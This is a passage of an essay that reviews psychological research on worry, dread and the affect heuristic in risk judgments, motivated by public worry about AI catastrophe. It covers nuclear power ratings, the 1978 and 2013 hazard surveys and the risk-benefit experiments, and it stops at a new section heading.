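# Worry as evidence: affect, dread and probability neglect in judgments of catastrophic risk, including AI

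## What worry, affect and probability are, and why people consult worry about AI

People often treat how worried they feel about a danger as a sign of how likely it is. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s, when they began asking the public to rate hazards such as pesticides and nuclear power. Their findings now bear on the newer worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The term "AI catastrophe" covers both outcomes.

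For most dangers, people can look for a record to estimate the probability. Insurers, for example, know roughly how many houses burn down in a year. AI catastrophe has no such record because it has never happened. Betting markets put a price on some events that happen only once, such as a particular election, but nobody could collect on a winning bet that humanity will go extinct. An optimist could instead pay a pessimist now and be repaid with interest if the world is still there on an agreed date, but the terms would depend on trust and how badly the pessimist wants money now, as well as on the probability. People are left with arguments, many of them technical, and the feelings that arguments, films and headlines produce. So they consult their own worry, or use polls and worried experts to consult other people's.

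### What people mean by "risk"

In ordinary speech, "the risk is high" can mean that a harm is likely, that it would be terrible, that the speaker feels uneasy, or that somebody ought to do something. These don't always go together, so each needs its own name. Judged probability is how likely a person says an event is, either as a number or on a verbal scale such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened. Worry is uneasy, repeated thought about a possible harm, and surveys usually measure it by asking people how worried or concerned they are. Willingness to act is what a person would do, pay or support to reduce the harm.

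Worry is related to fear, anxiety, dread and affect. Fear is the reaction to a threat that is present or about to arrive. Anxiety is a longer state of tense readiness for a threat that may or may not come. Merriam-Webster's *Dread* defines dread as great fear, especially of an approaching harm. English speakers often use these words interchangeably, and the chapter *Anxiety* (2010) criticises the resulting confusion. Affect is fainter than the others: a quick feeling that something is good or bad, which the person may not even notice. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, call it a "faint whisper of emotion" and point out how quickly the words "treasure" and "hate" evoke a feeling. Psychologists call using that feeling to judge how risky or beneficial something is the affect heuristic.

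People's responses to the risk of a brain tumour show how much the four can differ. According to *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, most people would put their own chance of getting one extremely low, but some of them would admit to being afraid of it. Some would also feel vulnerable at gut level, in the sense that they can easily imagine the diagnosis. These responses need not be mistaken. The textbook formula defines risk as probability multiplied by severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing $100. Extinction is about as severe as an outcome can be, so someone who puts its probability at one in a thousand can consistently worry about it a great deal. An onlooker would be wrong to infer from the worry that this person thinks extinction is likely.

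People's actions are no better a guide to what they think is probable. *Who Takes Precautionary Action in the Face of the New H1N1 Influenza?*, a study of who picked up free hand sanitizer, cites a meta-analysis in which vaccination correlated at 0.29 with the perceived probability of illness and at 0.23 with its perceived severity. Those correlations correspond to about 8% and 5% of the variation in who got vaccinated. In the British research behind *Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception*, people's feelings about cancer and their reflective judgments of their own risk were associated with an intention to change their behaviour, but their numerical estimates of likelihood were not. Nothing robustly predicted whether they changed it.

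Survey researchers have to measure these things separately, and the order of their questions affects the answers. In *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, Meier and Song (2025) asked each of 1,352 American adults a set of five-point questions about one of four hazards (tornadoes, lead contamination, heatwaves or days of poor air quality). The detailed questions covered how likely the hazard was in the respondent's community, how likely it was to hurt them, how severe the consequences would be, and how worried, concerned and afraid they felt. A general question covered how risky the hazard was. People who answered the general question first gave it an average of 4.08, while the detailed answers averaged about 3.1. People who answered the detailed questions first gave the general question an average of 3.74. People seem to give a more alarmed answer to a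 general question about risk than the detailed answers would justify.

Meier and Song's other result matters more for using worry as a clue. The combined score for severity and worry was 3.29 when those questions came first and 2.98 when the probability questions came first. The probability answers averaged 3.07 in either order. Thinking about the odds seems to have cooled people's feelings slightly. The effect is small (question order accounted for under 3% of the variation), and being asked about worry is much milder than being frightened. Most people also have some idea how often a tornado or a heatwave hits their town, which may have kept their probability answers steady. Their answers might be less steady for a hazard with no local history.

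### Risk as feelings

For most of the twentieth century, theories of choice under risk gave feelings almost no role. They assumed that a person judged how bad and how likely each outcome was, combined the two, and chose, and that any fear along the way was a by-product. Some theorists included emotions that people expect to have later, such as regret over a lost bet, but only as one more outcome to weigh. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) proposed a hypothesis about the emotions people have at the moment of deciding, above all fear, worry and dread.

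People evaluate a danger roughly as the older theories supposed, from its outcomes and their probabilities, and the evaluation produces feelings. Worry therefore reflects the evaluation to some extent, but feelings also depend on things that play little or no part in it, such as how vividly the person can picture the outcome, how soon it will come, and what mood they are already in. Some feelings arrive before any evaluation, as when a sudden noise frightens someone who does not yet know what made it. Feelings also affect the evaluation. In an experiment by Johnson and Tversky, people who had just read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates for unrelated causes of death, such as floods and disease, than people who had read happy ones. Both the evaluation and the feeling influence behaviour, and Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when the two conflict, the feeling often prevails,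 even against what the person thinks is best.

Fear of flying is an everyday example of worry that doesn't match a person's own probability estimate. A passenger may correctly judge that a crash is unlikely, and know that the drive to the airport was more dangerous than the flight, but still be afraid at take-off. The fear comes from other things, such as a clear mental picture of the plane falling, the fact that take-off is seconds away, and perhaps a bad night's sleep. The same person drives home without worrying, and may decide to drive the whole way next time.

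The evidence for the separate steps varies in quality. Timing is the easiest to isolate, since an event can come nearer without becoming more probable. Welch, one of the four researchers, offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed, but six of them backed out when the day came. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. The numbers are small, but the week's wait had presumably not made the joke more likely to fail. In another version, some students watched two minutes of Kubrick's *The Shining* before making their first choice. Only 6% of them agreed, compared with 33% of those who had not seen the clip, though the clip had no bearing on how the class would receive a joke.

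In a study of travel insurance by Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, people were willing to pay more for cover against death from "terrorist acts" than for cover against death from "all possible causes". The broader policy includes terrorism, so it cannot be worth less, but it brings fewer vivid images to mind.

A jelly bean experiment neatly supports the claim that feelings can lead people to act against their own judgment. Denes-Raj and Epstein, whose experiment Slovic and colleagues describe, offered people $1 for drawing a red bean. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. Only a dollar was at stake, which may have made them more willing to act on the feeling.

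A study that Loewenstein and colleagues ran for their article is weaker evidence. They asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, with five miles left to go and no other transport. On scales from 0 to 5, the students expected to be more worried than the average student at their university (3.71 against 3.16) and rated themselves more likely to get out and walk (2.93 against 2.39). Students who reported a larger gap in worry also tended to report a larger gap in their likelihood of getting out, with a correlation of 0.58. But the situation was imaginary, and a correlation doesn't show whether worry produced the choice. A drunk driver is also a real danger, so worry and a calm assessment of the risk would lead to the same choice. The study therefore provides little evidence about cases where they would lead to different ones.

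The article reports unpublished data from a study by Weber and Hsee of risky investments. Participants stated the most they would pay for each investment and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The prices varied with the probabilities of gain and loss. The worry ratings varied much less, and the effect was not statistically significant (an F value of 1.69, against 4.64 for prices). This fits the hypothesis, but the two F values differ only modestly, and a nonsignificant result does not prove that probability had no effect on worry. Experiments with electric shocks provide more dramatic demonstrations of probability neglect, in which a response barely changes while the odds change enormously.

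Feelings can still be useful. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues had people draw cards from four decks, two of which paid well but carried occasional losses so large that those decks lost money overall. Players with damage to the prefrontal cortex understood the game and wanted to win, but they returned to the bad decks sooner after a loss than other players did and often went bankrupt. Unlike these patients, the other players showed a stress response in their skin just before they reached for a bad deck. Damasio concluded that such reactions help people choose well. Loewenstein and colleagues accept the finding but caution that an experimenter could as easily build a game in which the frightening deck pays best, and then the fearless patients would come out ahead. Fear is a good guide when the frightening options tend to be the worse ones.

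### When worry counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the evidence is. A ratio of 1 means the observation gives no information about the claim. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the observation by the ratio gives the odds after it.

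Suppose a smoke alarm sounds on 95 of every 100 evenings with a fire and, because of burnt toast, on 5 of every 100 evenings without one. The alarm's likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19.

If fires happen on one evening in 10,000, an alarm raises the probability of fire to about 1 in 530. That is strong evidence, but burnt toast is still a much more likely explanation. In a household that burnt toast nearly every evening, the alarm would sound about as often without a fire as with one. The ratio would drop to about 1, and the alarm would be almost no evidence of fire, however loud it was, even though it would still go off in nearly every fire. To judge whether worry is informative, we likewise need to know how much people worry when there is little danger, as well as whether they worry when there is danger. A vivid picture, a near date or a low mood can raise worry in either case, which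 makes worry less informative, just as frequent burnt toast makes the alarm less informative.

People who worry more about a risk also tend to give higher estimates of it. *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* cites studies that found this for health, environmental and financial risks. These people may have noticed a real probability and worried accordingly. Equally, the worry may have raised their estimates, as the sad newspaper stories did, or a vivid image may have raised both. Worry is a sign of danger only in the first case, and a correlation across people does not distinguish the three. The same uncertainty applies to worry about AI, where there is no record of past catastrophes to check the estimates against.

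The questions to ask about any case of public worry are what made it rise and whether probability was among the causes. Experimenters can answer them directly by changing the odds of a harm while keeping everything else the same. Historical events sometimes provide rougher evidence, as when a danger grows and few people worry, or when fear jumps and people move from a safer activity to a more dangerous one.

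## Nuclear power and the ratings of thirty hazards

Car crashes kill far more people every year than nuclear power does, but nuclear power often feels more dangerous. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs published a study meant to explain such differences. They recruited 76 people in Oregon through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and asked them to judge thirty activities and technologies: nuclear power and other electric power; cars, motorcycles, bicycles, railways, airliners and private planes; police work, fire fighting and large construction; swimming, skiing, hunting, mountain climbing and American football; surgery, X-rays, vaccinations, antibiotics and contraceptives; home appliances, power mowers, spray cans, pesticides, food colouring and food preservatives; and alcohol, smoking and handguns.

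Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with nearly the same wording and published the instructions in full in *What makes risk acceptable?* Some participants judged the risk of dying from each item, counting everyone it might kill. For electricity, that meant the miners who dig the coal as well as people who get electrocuted. These participants ranked the thirty items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky got 20. Other participants did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then said whether each item was safe enough and, if not, how many times safer it should be.

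Finally, everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can protect someone
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel great dread
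- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

On the dread scale, participants rated how people in general feel about a hazard, so someone who was calm about nuclear power could still give it a high score. The scale is therefore a looser measure of worry than its name implies.

### Two factors, and where control belongs

The nine scales overlap. For example, participants tended to see voluntary risks as well known and controllable. Factor analysis summarises this kind of overlap. If pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry and trigonometry, a single "mathematics" score will predict all three marks fairly well. Factor analysis looks for a small number of such scores, called factors, that reproduce as much of the variation in the original measures as possible. It also gives each measure a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the two are related.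 The researchers then name each factor based on the measures with large loadings on it.

In 1978 two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the ratings. The larger one (59%) ran from old, voluntary and well-understood risks to new, involuntary and poorly understood ones, and researchers came to call it unknown risk. The smaller one (21%) mostly reflected how likely a mishap was to be fatal, with some contribution from dread and the potential to kill many people at once. It became known as the dread factor, and in later studies by the same group it also included lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Other researchers have used the two factors to study bird flu, genetically modified food and financial decisions, and some have rated AI on similar scales.

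Lack of control was not part of the dread factor at first. The loadings below come from the 1978 study and the replication Fox-Glassman and Weber ran in 2013.

| Scale | Unknown factor, 1978 | Dread factor, 1978 | Unknown factor, 2013 | Dread factor, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |
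| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |

In 1978 people associated lack of control with new and poorly understood risks, but by 2013 they associated it with dread. Both samples were small, and Fox-Glassman and Weber warn against comparing them closely, though their result matches the later studies.

Control has some effect on probability, since a careful person can reduce some risks, but a driver has far more control than an airline passenger and is in more danger. In 2013, lack of control did not by itself make an item seem riskier. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, each additional point of controllability went with a risk score 14.7 points *higher*. They point out that people knowingly take on many of the items that scored highest for risk, such as handguns, smoking and fire fighting. I would not put much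 weight on any single coefficient, because the nine scales overlap and there are only thirty items. Also, nuclear power itself had the lowest control score and the second-highest risk score. The safer conclusion is that people dread risks they can't control, but do not consistently judge them riskier.

### Few deaths in most years, very many in a bad one

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, compared the League's ratings with those of college students, members of a local group called the Active Club, and experts on risk. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty items, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. In Slovic's 1987 *Science* table, the experts ranked it twentieth. But the experts considered surgery, swimming, X-rays and ordinary electric power riskier than the lay groups did.

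The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean deaths per year. The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items, and the experts' risk scores correlated with them at 0.92. The correlations for the lay groups were 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Lay people might also have been judging annual deaths, but with worse information. If so, League members and students should have thought that nuclear power killed a great many people.

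The researchers asked participants to estimate the deaths from each item in an average year, and then how many times higher the figure would be in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, participants estimated few deaths in an average year, but almost 40% of them expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over 25% expected 100,000 or more. *Rating the Risks* concludes that the potential for disaster explains much or all of the discrepancy between nuclear power's high risk rating and the low estimate of its deaths in an average year, though it explains little about most of the other items, which rarely cause disasters.

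The rating is also hard to explain as an estimate of average annual deaths that includes disasters. Traffic accidents killed about 50,000 people a year in the United States at the time. Someone who expected 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year for nuclear power would have to expect one every other year for nuclear power to kill as many people as cars on average. Hardly anyone who expected few deaths in an average year can have believed that. People may instead have given extra weight to deaths that happen all at once. That isn't necessarily an error, and researchers disagree about whether dread expresses legitimate values.

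The researchers didn't ask how often a disastrous year would come. Someone who thought a nuclear disaster was fairly likely could have given the same answers as someone who thought it extremely unlikely but found it horrible to imagine. Anyone using the ratings as evidence about the probability of a disaster would need to know which of these views the respondents held, which can't be determined from the ratings.

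Participants rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of all nine scales. They saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants considered them more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and much less likely to kill. Four measures together predicted the average risk scores of League members and students with a correlation of 0.95: the estimated deaths in an average year, the multiplier for a disastrous year, the dread rating and the rating for fatal consequences. The experts' risk scores were not related to any of these scales.

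### How good were the experts' numbers?

For cars or handguns, whose victims have been counted, it is mostly fair to judge the public's ranking by the experts'. For nuclear power, the experts had to rely on calculations about accidents that had not happened. The main source was the American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a given year with 100 reactors running. Prompt deaths exclude later deaths from cancer, which the League members and students may have counted, so the two sets of figures may not measure quite the same thing.

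The committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study also thought the study overstated its precision. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes the committee as writing "we are certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. The chapter gives other examples of experts who were overconfident when they had to go beyond their data. Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the right answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. Engineers also typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams, although about 1 in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled.

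The experts' ranking is therefore better evidence about ordinary deaths than about rare disasters, and League members and students seem to have been reacting to the rare disasters. The public's estimate of a nuclear disaster could still be wrong.

Lay people also misjudged how many deaths ordinary causes produced. In one study from the same chapter, students and League members were told that cars killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the toll from forty other causes. They usually knew which causes were the most and least common. But they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, and murder about as many as stroke, when disease killed about 15 times as many as accidents and stroke about 11 times as many as murder. Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers on opposite coasts. The papers ran about three times as many articles about murders as about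 deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

After Combs and Slovic allowed for the true death rates, people's estimates of deaths still correlated closely with the deaths reported in the newspapers (0.89 and 0.85). Newspapers may have shaped people's beliefs, or editors may have printed what their readers already cared about, and the correlation can't show which. Either way, causes of death that got more coverage got higher estimates, even though people were asked for numbers and not feelings. League members and students nonetheless gave low estimates of deaths from nuclear power in an average year while rating it the riskiest thing on the list, which is more striking given how closely other estimates followed publicity.

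Publicity matters most for hazards that have no death toll to check against. In the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms, raised the possibility that newly made organisms might escape and cause harm. At first people praised them for being responsible. Then the debate became heated, and by one account quoted in the chapter, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The scientists soon regretted having spoken up. Slovic and his co-authors conclude that merely discussing an unlikely danger can make it easier to imagine, and so make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence says. The scientists' original concern may still have been justified, but the growth in public worry was poor evidence of growing danger, because the discussion would have increased worry even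 if the danger had stayed the same.

### The same questions in 2013

Nuclear power was no longer new by 2013, when Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. Of the remaining 75, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits. The questions took about 90 minutes and paid $3, so participants may not have thought carefully about all thirty items on all nine scales.

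The ranking by risk had changed little, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. Handguns came first with a score of 77, followed by nuclear power with 64. Smoking and fire fighting scored 56 each and motor vehicles 50. The nine scales again reduced to two factors, and the dread factor accounted for 37% of the variation, up from 21%.

Between 1978 and 2013, people came to see nuclear power as better understood, but most of the dread remained. In 1978 it was extreme on both the unknown factor and the dread factor. In 2013 it ranked only tenth on the unknown factor, but it still had the highest scores of any item for dread, involuntariness and the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal. Its score for killing many people at once was 5.97 out of 7, just behind airliners at 6.00. That was a little lower than in 1978, and Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that Chernobyl had receded in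 people's memories, though reactors at Fukushima had melted down only two years before the survey. The small drop in dread is hard to reconcile with a theory that people dread a technology mainly because it is unfamiliar.

*Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) says the early studies showed that dread was the major determiner of how the public perceived risk. The 2013 repetition gives this claim more qualified support. The dread factor as a whole went with higher risk scores, and together with the unknown factor it explained 60% of the variation between items. But risks that people considered *better* known also scored higher, by about as much. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine scales into one model, the single dread scale no longer made a significant difference. The scales overlap so heavily that the model may be unable to separate their effects,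 but the 2013 results still don't show that dread, apart from everything that goes with it, makes people judge a hazard riskier.

Risk scores were also no longer clearly related to how much people wanted risks reduced. In 1978 people wanted bigger reductions for items with higher risk scores, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 those correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Handguns had the highest risk score, but on average participants considered their current level of risk about acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber could not explain the change. The different sample may be the reason, since the League was a fairly uniform and environmentally minded group.

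### Sjöberg's objections

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, argued that the studies made the dread and unknown factors look more powerful than they are. His main complaint was that the researchers averaged each item's ratings over all participants before looking for patterns, which removes most of the disagreement between people.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 75 people rate the thirty hazards, and a pattern they all share accounts for 20% of the variation in each person's ratings. The other 80% comes from unrelated personal quirks. A model that captures the shared pattern perfectly will explain only 20% of the variation in any one person's ratings. But averaging the 75 sets of ratings mostly cancels out the quirks, so the variation they cause shrinks from 80 units to about 1 (80 divided by 75). The shared pattern still contributes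 20 units, so the same model now explains about 95% of the variation in the averages (20 out of 21).

In *Risk Perception*, a review of work on nuclear waste, Sjöberg (1998) concluded that most theories explained only a small or modest part of how risky people judged something to be, and even less of whether they found the risk acceptable. Sjöberg also noted that people's estimates of annual deaths were close to the true figure on average but varied tremendously between individuals.

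Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averages probably exaggerate how consistent any one person's judgments are. Their own participants disagreed a good deal, scoring 0.28 for dread and 0.24 for control on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means that everyone puts the items in the same order. But Fox-Glassman and Weber defend averages as a way to get a broad view of many hazards at once, and they needed to use them to match the 1978 methods.

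I think the averages are the right thing to study if we want to know why the public as a whole is more alarmed by nuclear power than by X-rays, because personal quirks are a distraction there. But those quirks matter a great deal if we want to learn something from one person's worry. The correlation of 0.95 in *Rating the Risks* describes the average League member or student, so we shouldn't expect the same formula to predict what a particular member thought.

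Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, also argued that the standard list of scales gives an incomplete account of why people accept or reject technologies, and that one important missing factor is the sense that a technology tampers with nature. Factor analysis can only summarise the scales researchers include, so if they never ask whether something seems unnatural, no factor for it will appear, however much it matters to participants.

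### Does worry even follow a person's own estimate?

Researchers sometimes measure risk perception by asking people how worried they are, as if the two were the same. Sjöberg (1998) reported in *Worry and Risk Perception* that people's worry and their ratings of risk were only weakly correlated, both for worry in general and when he asked about worry and risk for the same hazard. He argued that rating a risk is a more intellectual judgment, while worry tends to be an emotional reaction, and he suggested that the relation between the two might differ for abstract hazards and for ones people can see or feel.

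If Sjöberg is right, someone who hears that a neighbour is very worried about nuclear power can't infer much about how risky the neighbour thinks it is, let alone how risky it actually is. Worry would be evidence of danger only if it reflected the worrier's estimate of the risk and that estimate reflected the facts, and both links are weak.

Other studies found a closer relation between worry and judged risk. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* reports a survey in which 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts answered questions about a range of risks, including how likely each was to affect them and other people. Their worry depended largely on how probable they thought the harm was, and it largely explained how much they wanted themselves or the government to do about a risk. The experts gave lower probabilities than the non-experts. A second study with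 91 non-experts gave the same main results. In Norway, Rundmo surveyed 1,450 people between 1996 and 1998 and found that their judgments of risk were related to worry and concern, but not to their good or bad feelings in general.

These results may conflict less than they appear to. Since "risk" can refer to severity as well as likelihood, someone might rate a hazard as a high risk and still not worry, because it is so unlikely. Asking about probability directly avoids this ambiguity. It may also matter whether researchers compare people or hazards. One person may worry more about heart disease than about lightning because she thinks it more likely, while her equally well-informed brother worries about neither. The study of priorities found that worry and probability also largely explained why the same person wanted more done about some risks than others.

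Even the more favourable results come from questionnaires, so the worry may have raised the estimates instead of following from them. To find out, experimenters have to change how people feel about nuclear power and see whether their judgments of its risk change too.

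## Judging risk and benefit from one feeling

People tend to rate the hazards they consider riskier as less useful. They rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and fairly low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse. Fischhoff's group found this inverse relation in 1978, in the same study that introduced the nine scales. It puzzled researchers because a technology's benefits and its risks are different things. People enjoy roller blading, for example, for reasons unrelated to the chance that a car will hit them.

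If risk and benefit are related in the world at all, they probably rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that a very beneficial activity can be safe or dangerous, but that an activity with little benefit is unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would prohibit it if it were. They did not measure this, and smoking is an exception. Still, people rate the most useful technologies as the safest, and it would be odd if that were reliably true.

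In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic found that people's ratings of a hazard's risks and benefits depended on how they felt about it in general. People who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. Finucane and colleagues explained this with the affect heuristic. Over a lifetime, people come to attach good or bad feelings to the images and ideas in their memory, and together these feelings form what the researchers call an "affect pool". Someone judging how risky nuclear power is draws on this pool, because that is quicker than listing possible accidents and estimating their odds, and then draws on it again to judge the benefits. A bad overall feeling therefore leads to a high risk rating and a low benefit rating, even if the person knows nothing that connects the two.

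Such feelings can have trivial causes. Slovic (2000), in *Rational Actors and Rational Fools*, describes an experiment by Winkielman, Zajonc and Schwarz, who flashed a smiling face, a frowning face or a polygon for 1/250 of a second, too briefly for anyone to recognise it. Participants then saw a Chinese character for two seconds and said how much they liked it. They gave higher ratings to characters that followed a smile, and they kept to those ratings in a later session when the researchers switched the faces. But people might set a passing feeling aside when they judge how dangerous a reactor is, because that question has a correct answer, unlike how likeable a character is.

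People could also produce the inverse relation by reasoning. Someone might take "how risky is it?" to mean "how risky is it on balance, given the benefits?" and treat the benefit question the same way, so the two answers would move in opposite directions even if feelings played no part. Finucane and colleagues accepted that the 1994 results did not rule this out, and they tested two predictions of their own account. If people consult a feeling because it is quick, the inverse relation should get stronger when they have less time to think. If one feeling supplies both answers, information about a technology's risk alone should change how beneficial people think it is, and vice versa.

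### Ratings against the clock

To test the effect of time pressure, the researchers had 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rate 23 items, including bicycles, microwave ovens, pesticides and nuclear power plants. The students rated each item's risk to Australian society and, separately, its benefit, on scales from 1 to 7. For 28 of the students, a clock on the screen ran down from green to red in 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. The other 26 could take as long as they liked.

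The inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit was a little stronger for students under time pressure. Across items, average risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.80 with time pressure and −0.75 without it. Excluding two extreme items, cigarettes and solar power, weakened these correlations to −0.69 and −0.62. Within each student's own ratings, the correlation averaged −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that was borderline significant even in a one-tailed test.

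The difference was clearer when the researchers took one item at a time and checked whether students who saw more risk in it also saw less benefit. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and time pressure made it more negative for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, it went from 0.07 without time pressure to −0.71 with it. For nuclear power plants, it went from −0.07 to −0.30, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

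These results count against the idea that people subtract benefits from risks, because hurried students had less time to subtract and yet showed a stronger inverse relation between risk and benefit. But the time pressure saved only about a second per item. Hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per item on the risk scale and the others took about 5.5, so even the unhurried group can't have deliberated for long. With that extra second, students who thought something riskier than their classmates did saw hardly any less benefit in it.

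### Texts about only the risk or only the benefit

The second experiment was a natural next step after the earlier findings on nuclear power, because it changed people's view of a technology and then looked at what else changed. The participants were 219 undergraduates at the University of Oregon (the paper describes the sample as 213, but its four groups add up to 219). They rated how risky and how beneficial nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives were for American society, on scales from 1 to 10. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again.

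Each student read only one kind of text, which presented the risks as high, the risks as low, the benefits as high or the benefits as low. The instructions said that the technologies had another side, which the texts would not cover. Students in the low-risk group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, that federal regulators worked at every plant and that the accident at Three Mile Island had not harmed anyone's health. Their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits.

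Across the 12 combinations of four kinds of text and three technologies, the rating that the text was not about moved in the predicted direction in 10. Both exceptions involved texts about low benefits, one for nuclear power and one for food preservatives. The two ratings also tended to shift in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.75 between their shifts across the 12 combinations.

Individual students were much less predictable than the averages. Each read three texts, for a total of 657 attempts to change a judgment. The text moved the rating it was about in the intended direction in half of these attempts, left it unchanged in a third and moved it the wrong way in the rest. When the text worked, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of the attempts.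 Sjöberg's complaint about averages applies here too, because a single feeling explains the average shifts well but individual students' responses rather poorly.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the same texts and 1,552 participants, half American and half British. They published their methods and planned analyses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The main finding held up overall, with a correlation across the 12 cases of −0.87 for the Americans and −0.84 for the British, but the average changes for each kind of text show where it failed.

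| What people read | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change found by Efendic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology had few benefits rated its benefits lower, but they did not think it any riskier. This probably isn't chance, since the two exceptions in the original experiment were of the same kind. Efendic and colleagues suggest that a text about modest benefits may not arouse much feeling. They also suggest that people may have some sense of how risk and benefit are related, and so realise that a technology with few benefits is unlikely to be very dangerous.

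Neither team measured how participants felt about the three technologies, so neither showed that feelings explain why changing one rating changed the other. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge this and consider a non-emotional explanation still possible. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Someone who takes "beneficial to society" to mean "good for society on balance" would be right to raise the benefit rating after learning that nuclear power is safer than they had thought. The main evidence against this explanation is the time-pressure experiment, which had only 54 participants.

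### Separate ratings, and people who check their first answer

Asking people about both risk and benefit doesn't create the negative correlation between the two ratings. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* with 575 Swedish adults and a list of 64 activities. One group rated only the risks, another rated only the benefits, and a third rated both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.86 when different people supplied the two ratings and −0.85 when the same people supplied both.

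Skagerlund and colleagues also take the result as support for the affect heuristic, but their list of activities allows a simpler explanation. It included smoking and taking ecstasy as well as reading a book and taking a walk. An accurate, unemotional judge would also tend to rate the riskier activities on this list as less beneficial, because walking is both safer and better for people than smoking. The argument that risk and benefit should rise together concerns things that society permits and uses for some purpose, so it doesn't apply to a list that includes shoplifting.

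Their second study looked at differences between people. Forty-one students at Linköping University filled in the same kind of questionnaire and took tests of eight mental abilities. The correlation between each student's own risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.54 and ranged from −0.04 to −0.86. It tended to be weaker in students who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

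This fits the idea that people who check their first reaction rely less on feelings. The link with the puzzles remained (a correlation of 0.32) after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, while the links with numeracy and arithmetic disappeared. However, the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), and with 41 students and so many abilities tested, one such result could easily arise by chance. Skagerlund and colleagues also advise caution.

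### Counting the dead among people one knows

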